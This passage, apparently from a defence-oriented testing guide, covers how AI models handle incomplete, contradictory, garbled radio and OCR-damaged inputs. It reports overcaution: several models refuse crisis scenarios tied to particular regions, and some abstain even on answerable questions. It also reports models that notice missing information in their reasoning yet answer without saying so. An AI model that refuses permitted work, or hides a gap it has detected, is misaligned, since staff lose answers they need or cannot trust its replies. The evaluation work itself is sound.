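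Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best of the twenty models, getting 62 per cent of the requirements right, counting avoided mistakes as right, and a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 got 58 per cent right, Claude Opus 5 got 56 and GPT-6 Astra 53. With only ten scenarios, the weighted scores are uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so they don't reliably separate neighbouring models.

#### Which requirements models missed

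Pooled over sixteen of the models, the pass rate for positive requirements was 58.1 per cent when one document stated the answer, 49.0 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33.4 per cent when the answer was a judgement that appeared in no document. One such judgement, in a scenario about Cuba, was that protecting civilians now conflicted with preparing for a possible change of regime.

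Models left out or got wrong 42 per cent of the requirements whose answers were in a single document, so incomplete information can't be the whole explanation for their failures. In the Cuba scenario, one document lists seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the passage three times in one brief but mentioned only "willing regional partners", so it failed the requirement to name the governments.

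*MA-Bench* classifies 60 per cent of failed positive requirements as omissions and only 1.6 per cent as incorrect or unsupported content. An omission here is something the model left out of its brief, not something missing from the packet. The categories come from a keyword search of the judge's explanations, which left 28 per cent of the failures unclassified, so the true share of omissions could be considerably higher.

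The length limit also caused some omissions. The test cut every brief at 3,000 words, which left fewer than 18 words for each of the 170 requirements in the largest scenario. Without the limit, the models' weighted scores rose by an average of 0.098, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 0.514 to 0.699. A staff may well want a short brief, but leaving out a fact for lack of space is a different problem from failing to identify it.

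Mistakes with doubtful information were less common than omissions but perhaps more dangerous. The judge found about four listed mistakes in each brief, such as presenting a moderate-confidence assessment as confirmed. For requirements about known facts, it found the mistake 44 per cent of the time. These figures are less reliable than the pass rates. In a sample that four military planners also graded, the judge found a critical mistake in 10 of 22 cases, while a majority of the planners found one in only 2. Confusing wording may partly explain the difference, because a "pass" on these requirements meant that the brief had made the mistake.

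Across the whole sample, the judge matched the planners' majority verdict 78 per cent of the time, and it agreed with individual planners about as well as they agreed with each other. A second judge from another company produced nearly the same ranking of models. The ranking is therefore better supported than the exact number of mistakes.

#### The missing comparison

*MA-Bench* has no complete version of its packets, so it doesn't show how much the gaps and conflicts lower a model's score. The best model got about 62 per cent right, and it might do no better with every fact confirmed. No planning staff wrote a brief under the same conditions, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

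Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which supplies AI to the US military and so has a commercial interest in how buyers judge these systems. However, the packets, requirements, briefs and verdicts are published, so outsiders can check the work. A defence tester could also use the packets to build the missing comparison. Planners would write a second version of each packet with the gaps filled and the conflicts settled, and the same models would write briefs from both versions. The tester should compare results only on requirements whose answers are the same in both versions, and score separately whether the models recognise gaps.

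### Do models abstain when a fact is missing?

Neither military test measures abstention separately, so the evidence comes from civilian questions. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. For some mathematics and science questions, they deleted all the text before the final question. They then measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

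Recall varied from almost perfect on questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. The judge model that recognised abstentions was 88 per cent accurate on a hand-checked sample. The study used models such as GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, so its method is more useful today than its scores.

#### Reasoning models

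Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were worse at noticing gaps than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less on average.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the test was school mathematics problems, some with one necessary value removed, like a report missing its truck count. The reasoning versions again did worse, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

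The models also did worse than people. Of the 126 participants, 83 passed the attention checks, and these 83 recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance without spending longer on them. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw examples first and chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models had to abstain in their own words.

Models often detect that information is missing but answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of two open models. A DeepSeek model's reasoning mentioned the missing information on 45 per cent of unanswerable questions, but the model abstained on only 19 per cent. For Qwen3, the figures were 53 and 21 per cent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly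 reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution without stating this in the answer.

A doubt that appears only in the model's reasoning is little use to a staff officer who sees only the answer. Testers should grade the final answer and, where they can see the reasoning, separately record whether it mentions the gap. A model that mentions the gap in its reasoning but answers anyway may need only a better instruction.

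An instruction did help in the experiment by Gu and colleagues. It told the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information. The team also trained the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it:

| | DeepSeek: abstains when facts are missing | DeepSeek: correct when they are present | Qwen3: abstains when facts are missing | Qwen3: correct when they are present |
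|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| With the instruction | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| After training | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The instruction roughly tripled abstention and lowered scores on answerable questions by about three points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often facts are missing in practice. Testers should use the same instructions as the real system, because a model tested without them could perform far worse than the one staff will use.

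These matched comparisons all involve fairly small open models, so they don't settle how today's largest models behave. In *MA-Bench*, raising the reasoning effort of five commercial models from low to high changed their scores by at most 0.08, with no consistent direction. In WARBENCH, reasoning raised decision quality by 0.02 on average and legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points, but only on complete scenarios. There is no good evidence that reasoning makes a model more likely to flag missing information, so testers should check this at the reasoning setting they plan to use.

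#### Abstaining too often

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model detects missing information. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong option in its place. GPT-6 Astra abstained on 63.0 per cent of questions when the correct answer was present. Replacing the correct answer raised that rate by only 11.1 percentage points, the largest increase of any model. When the correct answer was present, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, and the Claude models abstained on 36 to 49 per cent of questions.

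Astra's 74 per cent abstention on the unanswerable versions is weak evidence of caution, because most of it has little to do with whether an answer is available. The increase in abstention from the answerable to the unanswerable versions was statistically significant for only two of the eight models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Questions about Arctic science also test knowledge, not just reading, so a model may abstain because it doesn't know the answer.

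The Kell Bridge test therefore needs two abstention rates, one for questions with a recoverable answer and one for questions without. If a model abstains on 80 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 5 per cent of the answerable ones, it is responding to the missing information. Rates of 80 and 70 per cent would mostly show a general reluctance to answer.

Tests on contradictory reports need the same check. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models on retrieved passages, many models relied on one source without comparing it with the others, much as WARBENCH describes. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction and abstained, but it also had the highest rate of abstaining when the passages contained an answer, at 26 per cent. A headquarters that chose it for its perfect record on contradictions would find that it often abstained on clear reports too.

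The format of the question can also affect abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) removed the "I don't know" option from an existing multiple-choice test because the option gives every question a valid answer. A multiple-choice defence test still needs a "the text does not say" option, but this may prompt the model to consider a possibility that no staff officer would mention. Free answers are therefore better for measuring abstention, with multiple choice as a supplement that takes less work.

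### Refusals in crisis scenarios

A refusal also leaves the officer without an answer. Both military tests recorded refusals, and in both the rate depended heavily on the scenario.

GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of WARBENCH's complete scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1 per cent. The large open models refused between 2.9 and 5.1 per cent, and the small ones no more than 1.5 per cent. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused any of the 13 scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although Li and colleagues describe these as equally violent.

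A higher refusal rate did not mean better legal compliance. Claude refused less often than Gemini but respected 92 per cent of the legal constraints, compared with Gemini's 85 per cent. The small models refused almost nothing and respected fewer than 40 per cent.

In *MA-Bench*, a content filter stopped nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs partway through, without a refusal message. All nine came from two of the ten scenarios, and in one of those the filter stopped all five attempts. No other model had a brief stopped. Fable scored 0.428 with the nine briefs graded as delivered and 0.510 with them excluded, about level with Claude Opus 5.

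Fable always produced a brief in eight of the ten scenarios and almost never did in the other two, so its average refusal rate of 18 per cent would mislead a headquarters. Testers should report refusals for each scenario, include scenarios from the regions where the headquarters expects to work, and give the score both with and without the refused items.

Neither test shows whether missing or contradictory information changes the refusal rate. A tester can measure this with matched pairs by recording whether the model answers, abstains or refuses for each version. If a model answers on the clean report and refuses on the damaged one, accuracy falls for the user, but the drop isn't evidence that the model misread the report.

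## Testing on fragmentary messages and radio transcripts

Even a complete patrol report can arrive garbled if the operator types in a hurry, the radio link fades or speech-recognition software transcribes words incorrectly. The US Navy began testing programs on rough text in the 1980s at the Message Understanding Conferences. Research teams had to run their programs on a shared set of test messages before they could attend.

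### The naval messages of 1989

The first conference, in 1987, had no formal evaluation. The second, in June 1989, used reports of sightings and engagements at sea. These were short teletype messages with much jargon, many misspellings and missing punctuation, according to Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues in *The TACITUS System*. Each program had to fill in a ten-slot form with details such as the type of event, who acted, when and where.

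Grishman and Sundheim's *Message Understanding Conference* gives the two measures the organisers devised for scoring the forms. Recall is the number of correctly filled slots divided by the number of filled slots in the answer key. Precision is the number of correctly filled slots divided by the number of slots the program filled. If the Kell Bridge report breaks off before the direction, the key contains only the number of trucks and the time. A program that fills in both correctly and leaves the direction blank scores 100 per cent on both measures. If it also fills in "north", its recall stays at 100 per cent but its precision falls to 67 per cent, so these measures still suit a test on broken messages.

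In *Establishing Performance Baselines for Text Understanding Systems*, Sundheim called the results encouraging because some of the nine programs filled a high proportion of the slots very accurately. But the final test had only five messages and a crude scoring method, and Sundheim's *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* explains that the organisers decided not to publicise the scores. The organisers describe no clean version of the same messages, so the test could not show how much the rough text mattered. In 1991 the conferences switched to news reports about terrorism, which government staff had already edited.

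### Making the damage

Today's testers can start from clean items and damage them by rule. This plan extends the one for the Kell Bridge task, again with invented severity levels:

| Damage | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraphic style | Drop "the", "a" and forms of "to be" | Also drop prepositions and use the unit's abbreviations |
| Hurried typing | Swap, drop or mistype a letter in 1 word in 20 | The same in 1 word in 4 |
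| Dropped words | Delete 1 word in 20 | Delete 1 word in 4 |
| Cut-off transmission | Remove 10% of the words from one end | Remove 50% from one end |
| Speech-recognition errors | Add noise until up to 10% of words are wrong | Add noise until more than 30% are wrong |

Rewriting a message in telegraphic style can change its meaning. If a patrol "saw 12 trucks while heading north", a rule that drops small words produces "SAW 12 TRUCKS HEADING NORTH", which reads as though the trucks were heading north. Typing errors do the most harm in numbers, because a reader can correct "nroth" but can't tell that "0649" should be "0640". Errors in letters and errors in digits therefore need separate test runs.

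Random deletion affects short messages unevenly. The clean Kell Bridge report has 17 words, and a program that deletes each word with a probability of 1 in 20 leaves 42 per cent of such reports unchanged. At a probability of 1 in 4, it damages nearly all of them, and all five words that contain the answers ("0640", "14", "March", "12" and "north") survive in only 24 per cent.

A fading radio link also tends to lose several words in a row. To imitate this, the tester can simulate a link that switches between a good and a bad state and deletes every word sent in the bad state. If the link turns bad after a good word with probability *p* and recovers after a lost word with probability *r*, it loses *p*/(*p* + *r*) of the words on average, in runs averaging 1/*r* words. Setting *p* to 1/12 and *r* to 1/4 removes about a quarter of the words, in runs averaging four words.

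To simulate cut-off transmissions, the tester should cut the start of some messages and the end of others, since operators sometimes begin speaking before the radio transmits. The first eight words of the Kell Bridge report, "At 0640 on 14 March, 12 fuel trucks", contain the time and the number of trucks, while the last nine contain only the direction.

Speech-recognition errors are best generated from audio. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) mixed recorded speech with noise at set signal-to-noise ratios, measured in decibels (dB). The ratio is 20 log₁₀(‖*x*‖/‖*n*‖), where ‖*x*‖ is the strength of the speech signal and ‖*n*‖ is the strength of the noise. To reach a chosen ratio *s*, the tester multiplies the noise by ‖*x*‖/(‖*n*‖ · 10^(*s*/20)) before adding it to the speech. At 20 dB the speech is ten times as strong as the noise, at 0 dB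 they are equal, and at −20 dB the noise is ten times as strong as the speech.

The same signal-to-noise ratio can make one recording unintelligible and leave another clear. Javadi and colleagues therefore searched, for each pairing of speech and noise, for the lowest ratio at which the model kept its errors below a set limit. A defence tester can use the same search, but should run it with one reference recogniser and then give every system the same recordings. If the search were run separately for each system, a good recogniser would get noisier audio and look no better than a poor one.

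### Word error rate

The usual measure of transcript quality is the word error rate (WER), which has a counterpart for single characters in tests on scanned documents. It counts the words that the transcript substitutes (*S*), deletes (*D*) and inserts (*I*), and divides the total by the number of words in the correct text (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*

Suppose a recogniser turns the Kell Bridge report into "At 0640 on 14 March 12 few old trucks crossed Bell Bridge heading north by Patrol B". It contains these errors:

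| Correct text | Transcript | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| fuel | few | Substitution |
| (nothing) | old | Insertion |
| Kell | Bell | Substitution |
| reported | (nothing) | Deletion |

Four errors in 17 words give a word error rate (WER) of 23.5 per cent. The number of trucks, their direction and the time are still correct, but the bridge's name is wrong.

A much lower rate can do more harm. Both of these transcripts of "The trucks crossed Kell Bridge heading north" have one error in seven words, or 14.3 per cent:

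| Transcript | Error | Which way were the trucks heading? |
|---|---|---|
| "Trucks crossed Kell Bridge heading north" | "The" is missing | North |
| "The trucks crossed Kell Bridge heading south" | "South" replaces "north" | South, which is false |

Testers should therefore also report how often the transcription preserves each fact in the answer key, with separate figures for numbers, directions, times and names.

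### Typing errors

In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, typing errors and odd spacing hurt models' performance more than tidy paraphrases did, but those errors were artificial. Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, asked six models to classify 15,160 real Twitter posts from 19 disasters into categories such as urgent requests or damage to infrastructure. GPT-4o did best, with 80 per cent correct when it saw no examples first.

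The team then estimated how features of a post related to the chance of a correct answer, for GPT-4o and for the small model Mistral 7B. For GPT-4o, each extra typo was associated with about 6 per cent lower odds of a correct answer, equivalent to a drop from an 80 per cent chance to about 79 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of two percentage points to no loss, and Mistral's result was even less certain. The paper lists typographical errors among the "significant challenges" for the models, but neither estimate is statistically significant. The evidence that both models did worse on longer posts was stronger.

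The posts with typos also differed from the others in content, so the two sets were not matched pairs. Misspellings also interfere less with categorising a message than with extracting facts from it. "Watr and food needed" is plainly a request, whereas a wrong digit in a grid reference sends the supplies to the wrong place. A small effect on sorting posts is therefore weak evidence that errors would do little harm when a model reads patrol reports. All six models are now old.

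### What real radio transcripts look like

Police radio is a useful civilian stand-in for military voice traffic because officers and dispatchers exchange short, noisy messages full of codes. In *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected about 62,000 transmissions from Chicago, averaging less than three seconds each. They found that even people struggled to transcribe them, so a "correct" transcript needs at least two listeners.

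Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, tested two current open recognisers on recordings from Chicago and Baltimore. They calculated the WER before and after converting numbers and spellings to a standard form, so that "ten four" and "10-4" would match:

| Recogniser | City | WER before conversion | WER after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
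| Whisper large-v3 | Baltimore | 60.1% | 36.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Chicago | 72.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | Baltimore | 67.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR | Chicago | 37.6% | 34.4% |

In Baltimore, almost half of Qwen's apparent errors were only differences in formatting. A defence test also needs to convert times, grid references and call signs to a standard format before scoring, or it will count "zero six four zero" as an error when the reference transcript has "0640".

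The remaining errors look nothing like random deletions. Here are some of the transcripts that improved most when the team trained Qwen further on police audio:

| What the speaker said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "935" | "nice to meet you" | "935" |
| "Charlie 22" | "are they playing too" | "Charlie 22" |
| "771" | "i do not have anyone" | "71" |
| "2471" | "it is your 1st time i" | "2475" |

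These extreme cases show what damage generated by rules leaves out. A message with deleted words looks broken, but "nice to meet you" is fluent English with no sign that a number is missing. Its WER is 133 per cent, counting each digit as a word, because the recogniser replaced three words and inserted a fourth. The training reduced the WER for "2471" to 25 per cent, but "2475" is arguably the more dangerous transcript because it looks like a real number.

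Speech recognisers also tend to miss the words that matter most. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts from an older version of Whisper with human transcripts of 25,893 Baltimore recordings. Whisper undercounted "10", "4" and "9", which occur in common police codes, and "Adam", which stands for the letter A. A test that deleted the same number of words at random would affect codes and small talk equally, so it would probably understate the loss of facts.

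Testers can still use poor transcripts to estimate how often a word or phrase occurs in radio traffic, which helps fill the frequency column of the test plan. Molloy and colleagues take the recogniser's average count over a large collection and correct it using a small sample that people have transcribed. Suppose the recogniser finds "north" 0.10 times per message in the large collection. In the sample, it finds the word 0.08 times per message and people find it 0.12 times, so the recogniser undercounts by 0.04. Adding this to 0.10 gives a corrected estimate of 0.14.

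The team checked the method on 259 police keywords by resampling the Baltimore data, with a fifth of the recordings transcribed by hand. The corrected estimates had reliable 95 per cent confidence intervals for 56 per cent of the keywords, compared with 43 per cent for the recogniser alone and 27 per cent for the hand-transcribed sample alone. The method corrects only totals, so it can't help an officer who needs to know what one patrol said.

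To measure how a language model handles a bad transcript, which these error rates do not capture, the tester asks it the same question twice, once with a careful human transcript of the recording and once with the recogniser's version. As before, blind readers write an answer key from each version, so the tester can distinguish facts the recogniser lost from facts the model misread.

### Can a model tell when it has misheard?

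Some newer models process sound directly, without a separate recogniser. Javadi and colleagues added noise to recordings at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 20 dB and had one such model, Qwen2-Audio-7B, transcribe them. Separately, they asked the model whether its transcription of each recording would be free of errors. It mostly answered yes, even for recordings it transcribed badly. Showing it one reliable and one unreliable example first helped only a little.

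The model contains better information about how accurately it processed a recording than its answers show. Its audio encoder converts sound into lists of numbers and passes them to the part that writes text. Javadi and colleagues trained a small classifier on those numbers to sort recordings into four levels, from no errors to a WER above 30 per cent. The classifier chose the right level for 83 per cent of test recordings, and for 80 per cent when the voices, noise and rooms were all of a new kind. Using the noise ratio alone gave the right level for 65 and 61 per cent respectively.

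The recordings were read speech, such as audiobooks, with noise or music added, and the team discarded cases where the levels were hard to separate. Real radio speech would probably lower these figures. The safest finding to apply to a defence test is that asking a model whether it heard correctly is a poor check.

### From police radio to military radio

The kinds of error found in police radio should carry over to military radio better than the error rates. Military operators also send short bursts with call signs, spelled letters and strings of digits, and these caused many of the police recognisers' errors. But police codes are often numbers, while many military brevity codes are ordinary words with a special meaning. A recogniser may transcribe such a word correctly and the language model may still read it in its everyday sense, so a perfect WER would not show that the model had understood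 the message.

Accents are a larger unknown. An average over the officers and dispatchers of two American cities cannot predict how a recogniser will handle a coalition network on which Polish, Korean and American officers all speak English. Even a move between those two cities caused trouble. When Chaparala and colleagues trained Whisper on human transcripts from Baltimore, its WER on Chicago radio rose from 111 to 119 per cent. Training on Chicago lowered its WER on Baltimore radio only from 89 to 86 per cent. (The paper does not explain why these rates are so much higher than those in its main results, so the changes are more informative than the levels.)

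A headquarters therefore needs recordings from its own networks. Its operators, including allied ones, can read the clean items aloud over the radios they normally use, at several distances and with vehicle noise. Exercises provide more natural speech, and when staff also file a written report of the same event, the tester can check the transcript against it.

### Read-back, confidence marks and correction

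In a read-back, the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms or corrects it. Software could repeat the message, and the classifier from Javadi and colleagues could determine when a read-back is needed. Across three audio models, it recognised 98.6 to 99.5 per cent of the recordings that each model could transcribe perfectly, so it would seldom interrupt a clear message. But the team did not test whether asking people to repeat themselves led to better answers.

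A tester can measure this by planting errors in the read-backs and counting how many the senders catch. The software should repeat the facts it is about to pass on, such as "12 trucks, north, 0640", because repeating the raw transcript would not expose a mistake the language model made after transcription. The test should also record the extra time on air, since a patrol under fire or keeping radio silence may be unable to answer.

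Government transcribers put parentheses around words they were unsure of in some of the broadcasts used for the 1991 Message Understanding Conference. The organisers deleted the parentheses to simplify the texts, but a crisis test should keep such marks. If a transcript reads "heading (north)", a sound answer gives the heading as north and notes that the word is uncertain. Running the same items with and without the marks shows whether they affect the model's answers.

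Confidence marks are useful only if the software's confidence tracks its errors. Chaparala and colleagues tried discarding police transcripts when the recogniser's average log-probability fell below −1, a typical probability of 37 per cent for each word-piece. This removed less than two of about 24 hours of audio in each trial, although more than a third of the words were wrong. They conclude that the recognisers' confidence may not suit such noisy speech. The threshold may also be at fault, because it was Whisper's default. When Javadi and colleagues set thresholds from labelled examples, they put 69 per cent of Qwen2-Audio's recordings and 82 per cent of another model's at the right level using word probabilities alone. A headquarters should therefore set its threshold from a hand-checked sample of its own traffic before it gives up on confidence marks.

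The riskiest remedy is to have a second model correct the transcript. *NOMAD* (Granger, Meyers and colleagues, 1983) described a program that filled in missing words in terse Navy messages based on what usually happens at sea, but the program worked interactively with a user. A language model working alone can't check its corrections with a user and relies mainly on what sounds plausible.

Chaparala and colleagues used a second model to filter transcripts but not rewrite them. Llama 3 8B judged whether each transcript sounded like real police radio and rejected about a third of the Baltimore audio. The training transcripts it accepted still had a WER of 33 per cent, down from 39 per cent before filtering. A model almost nine times as large did no better overall.

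The team also retrained the recogniser on the accepted transcripts and repeated the cycle. By the third round, Llama accepted more of the Baltimore audio, but the WER of what it accepted had risen from 33 to 37 per cent. The transcripts may have become more like police radio without becoming more accurate. A correcting model could go wrong in the same way, and it would also overwrite the evidence.

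An ordinary accuracy score can miss this. Here is an invented test of 100 messages that all originally stated a direction:

| | Right direction | Wrong direction | Direction visibly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's transcript | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| After correction | 88 | 12 | 0 |

The correcting model fixed five of the wrong directions and made two of the right ones wrong. It also filled all eight gaps with guesses, five of which happened to be correct. Accuracy rose by eight points, but the transcripts contain as many false directions as before, and an officer can no longer see which messages originally lacked a direction. The tester should therefore count repairs, new errors and filled gaps separately, and the system should show staff the original transcript beside the corrected one.

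## Testing on scanned documents with OCR errors

A scanned page, like a radio transcript, can lose or change a fact without any visible sign, but it passes through more software before a model answers from it. Suppose a headquarters scans an old typed patrol log that has two columns and the date at the top. The Kell Bridge report is near the bottom of the first column. Staff query the log through a RAG system, so the model sees only the passages that a search finds.

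| Step | What the software does | What could happen to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Turns the page into an image | A fold hides the word "north" |
| Layout detection | Finds columns and tables and sets the reading order | Lines from the second column run into the report, so the trucks get another patrol's time |
| Character recognition | Turns shapes into characters | "12" becomes "72" |
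| Splitting | Cuts the text into short passages | The date ends up in a different passage |
| Retrieval | Picks the passages that best match the question | "Kell Bridge" has become "Keil Bndge", so the search misses it |
| Answer | The model replies from those passages | The model describes traffic on another bridge |

Testers should save the output of every step and check whether each fact in the answer key is still in it, because the final answer doesn't show which step failed.

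### Character error rate

Testers measure OCR quality with the character error rate (CER), the character-level version of the word error rate. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text. If the software turns "12 fuel trucks" into "72 fuel truck", it makes two errors in 14 characters, counting spaces, so the CER is 14.3 per cent. Some researchers report character accuracy instead, which is 1 − CER and can fall below zero. Kjersten (2011), in *Arabic Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Evaluation*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, recorded negative accuracy for some pages because the software had added more characters than the page contained.

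A CER that sounds low can still ruin numbers. If each character has the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, a string of *n* characters survives intact with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ:

| Characters wrong | Ten-character grid reference intact | All eight digits in the Kell Bridge report intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 92% |
| 2% | 82% | 85% |
| 5% | 60% | 66% |
| 10% | 35% | 43% |

The top row is the mild level in the Kell Bridge plan and the bottom row is the severe level, so severe damage would leave the numbers intact in fewer than half of the reports.

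Real OCR errors cluster, because a smudge or a fold damages several neighbouring characters. Suppose one page in ten has a character error rate (CER) of 20 per cent and the other nine have no errors. The average CER is still 2 per cent, but 91 per cent of the grid references survive, compared with 82 per cent if the errors were spread evenly. Testers should therefore report both the average CER and how it varies between pages.

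The CER also counts every wrong character equally. A ten-digit military grid reference gives the distances east and north in metres, with five digits for each. An error in the last digit of either number moves the point by less than 10 metres, while an error in the first digit moves it by at least 10 kilometres.

As with typing errors, a misread number is usually worse than a broken word. "Ke11 Bridge" is visibly damaged, but a misread "72 fuel trucks" looks normal, and a spelling check won't catch it because any string of digits is a valid number. This sometimes happens with words too. Voss and Van Ess-Dykema (2000), in *When is an Embedded MT System "Good Enough" for Filtering?*, found Arabic words that OCR had turned into other valid Arabic words. The test report should therefore count visibly damaged facts separately from facts that are false but look normal.

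### Making the damaged pages

The fastest method is to change random characters in clean text. This gives an exact error rate, but most of the errors are obvious. If a program replaces a digit with a random letter or digit, treating capitals as separate characters, the result is another digit only 9 times in 61. Errors like "1k trucks" and "Q2 trucks" are far easier for a model to detect than "72 trucks". Random edits also leave columns, tables and reading order untouched.

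A better program copies the mistakes that real OCR software makes. Kjersten describes how to collect them. The tester transcribes a sample of scanned pages by hand, then counts how often the software reads each true character as each other character. If the sample contains 1,000 ones and the software reads 30 of them as sevens, the program turns 3 per cent of ones into sevens. Pairs of characters need their own counts, since "rn" can become "m". Mistakes that never occur in the sample should get a small probability too, because a larger sample would contain some of them. This method produces believable wrong numbers, but it still doesn't reproduce lost columns or crossed-out words. It also spreads errors evenly unless the tester adds clusters, and the counts apply only to the OCR software and kind of page sampled.

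Testers can print clean items, damage the paper and scan it, which sends the text through the whole chain from scanner to language model. However, new printouts are too clean to be realistic. Laoudi, Tate and Voss (2004), in *Towards an Automated Evaluation of an Embedded MT System*, laser-printed and scanned 100 Arabic documents and described the results as an upper bound on OCR performance.

Kjersten's report shows how far such an upper bound can be from accuracy on real pages. It used 117 documents from an Army collection of about two million noisy Arabic images, which included faded, blurred and partly handwritten pages. The software read the originals with 22 per cent character accuracy. When Kjersten saved typed transcriptions of the same documents as clean images, accuracy rose to 60 per cent. (The 60 per cent figure can't be quite right, because it is lower than the figures for both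 parts of the collection, 70.1 and 60.3 per cent.) The clean images had never been on paper, so printing them and then photocopying, folding and stamping the printouts would close some of the gap, but it would not reproduce old typefaces or notes in the margin.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, produced realistic damage more quickly by distorting page images on a computer and then running real OCR on them. One annotator kept adjusting the distortions until another, who didn't know what had changed, could no longer pick out the artificial pages. This process produced eight kinds of distortion, such as watermarks and thickened strokes.

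In a defence test, distorted images can supply most of the variants, and testers can check whether these are realistic against a smaller set of real pages from the headquarters' files. Text edits based on observed OCR confusions are best for testing misread numbers, because the tester can choose exactly where they go.

### Where in the chain answers go wrong

Zhang and colleagues built the OHRBench benchmark from 1,261 PDF documents, including manuals, laws, newspapers and administrative papers. It has 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions from corrected text, and the team removed those a model could answer without the document.

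Their design separates the damage done by OCR from the damage done by search. In some runs the model received the page that contained the answer, and in others it received the two passages that the search ranked highest. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how well the words of a reply match those of the correct answer. They are averages for two small models, and the OCR text comes from the best of the six systems tested:

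| | Model gets the right page | Model gets what the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected text | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| OCR text | 37.5 | 31.1 |

OCR errors lowered the score by 6.4 points when the model had the right page and by 5.0 points when it relied on search. Relying on search lowered the score by 7.8 points even with corrected text. A defence tester who compared only the best score with the worst would blame OCR for the whole 12.8-point drop, although more than half of it would remain with perfect OCR. Testers should therefore run both corrected and OCR text, each with the right page supplied and with search.

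The loss also depended on where the answer was. For the same OCR system, scores in the search runs fell from 45.0 to 40.6 for answers in plain text, from 32.9 to 19.0 for answers in charts, and from 18.7 to 8.8 for answers that spanned paragraphs the software had to put in order. Another system, MinerU, scored 17.8 on those paragraph questions but 9.3 on charts. An overall score would therefore be a poor guide for choosing a system for a headquarters whose files are mostly tables and forms.

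Average error counts were not a much better guide. MinerU's text contained fewer errors than text from Marker, a rival tool, but the search found less of the evidence in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured damage by the share of questions whose evidence had changed. When more than 60 per cent of questions were affected, scores fell by nearly half for most of the search methods and models.

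That measure fits a RAG test better than the CER does, but for military use testers should check each fact in the answer key instead of overall similarity. Zhang and colleagues counted evidence as undamaged if it matched the original by more than 95 per cent, so a 90-character patrol report in which 12 has become 72 would pass.

Formatting differences did less harm than misread text. Converting tables between formats or adding markup for bold type hardly affected scores on questions about plain text, but it lowered retrieval scores by up to 12.7 per cent and answer scores by up to 9.1 per cent on questions about tables, formulas and charts.

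### Good OCR and wrong answers

OHRBench is almost two years old, and both OCR systems and language models have improved since. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, May 2026) tests newer ones. Its benchmark, InduOCRBench, contains 570 documents from real workplaces, chosen to include many examples of eleven awkward types. Ten OCR systems converted them all to text. GPT-5 then answered questions from each system's text, using the same search software each time, and a judge model graded the answers.

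Sun and colleagues sort the document types into four regimes by comparing OCR accuracy with answer accuracy:

| Regime | Example | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR is reliable (both high) | Documents in various fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| The model compensates (OCR lower, answers high) | Busy backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Both are weak | Very long pages, such as receipts | 23.6% | 42.6% |
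| OCR has a blind spot (OCR high, answers low) | Pages where formatting carries meaning | 82.9% | 53.0% |

When a page keeps its structure and only scattered characters are wrong, a model can compensate because it can often infer the missing part from the surrounding text. This works much less well for a damaged grid reference than for a damaged word. When the structure breaks up, as on very long or very wide pages, the model can't work out which figures belong together.

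Errors in the blind spot are the most dangerous, because the usual quality check doesn't detect them. In one example, a contract sets a 60-day deadline and a penalty of $2,000 a day, with the earlier figures of 90 days and $5,000 struck through. The OCR software read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model couldn't identify the terms in force and attributed the conflict to a drafting error. The same problem would arise with an order on which an officer had crossed out 0640 and written 0710 beside it.

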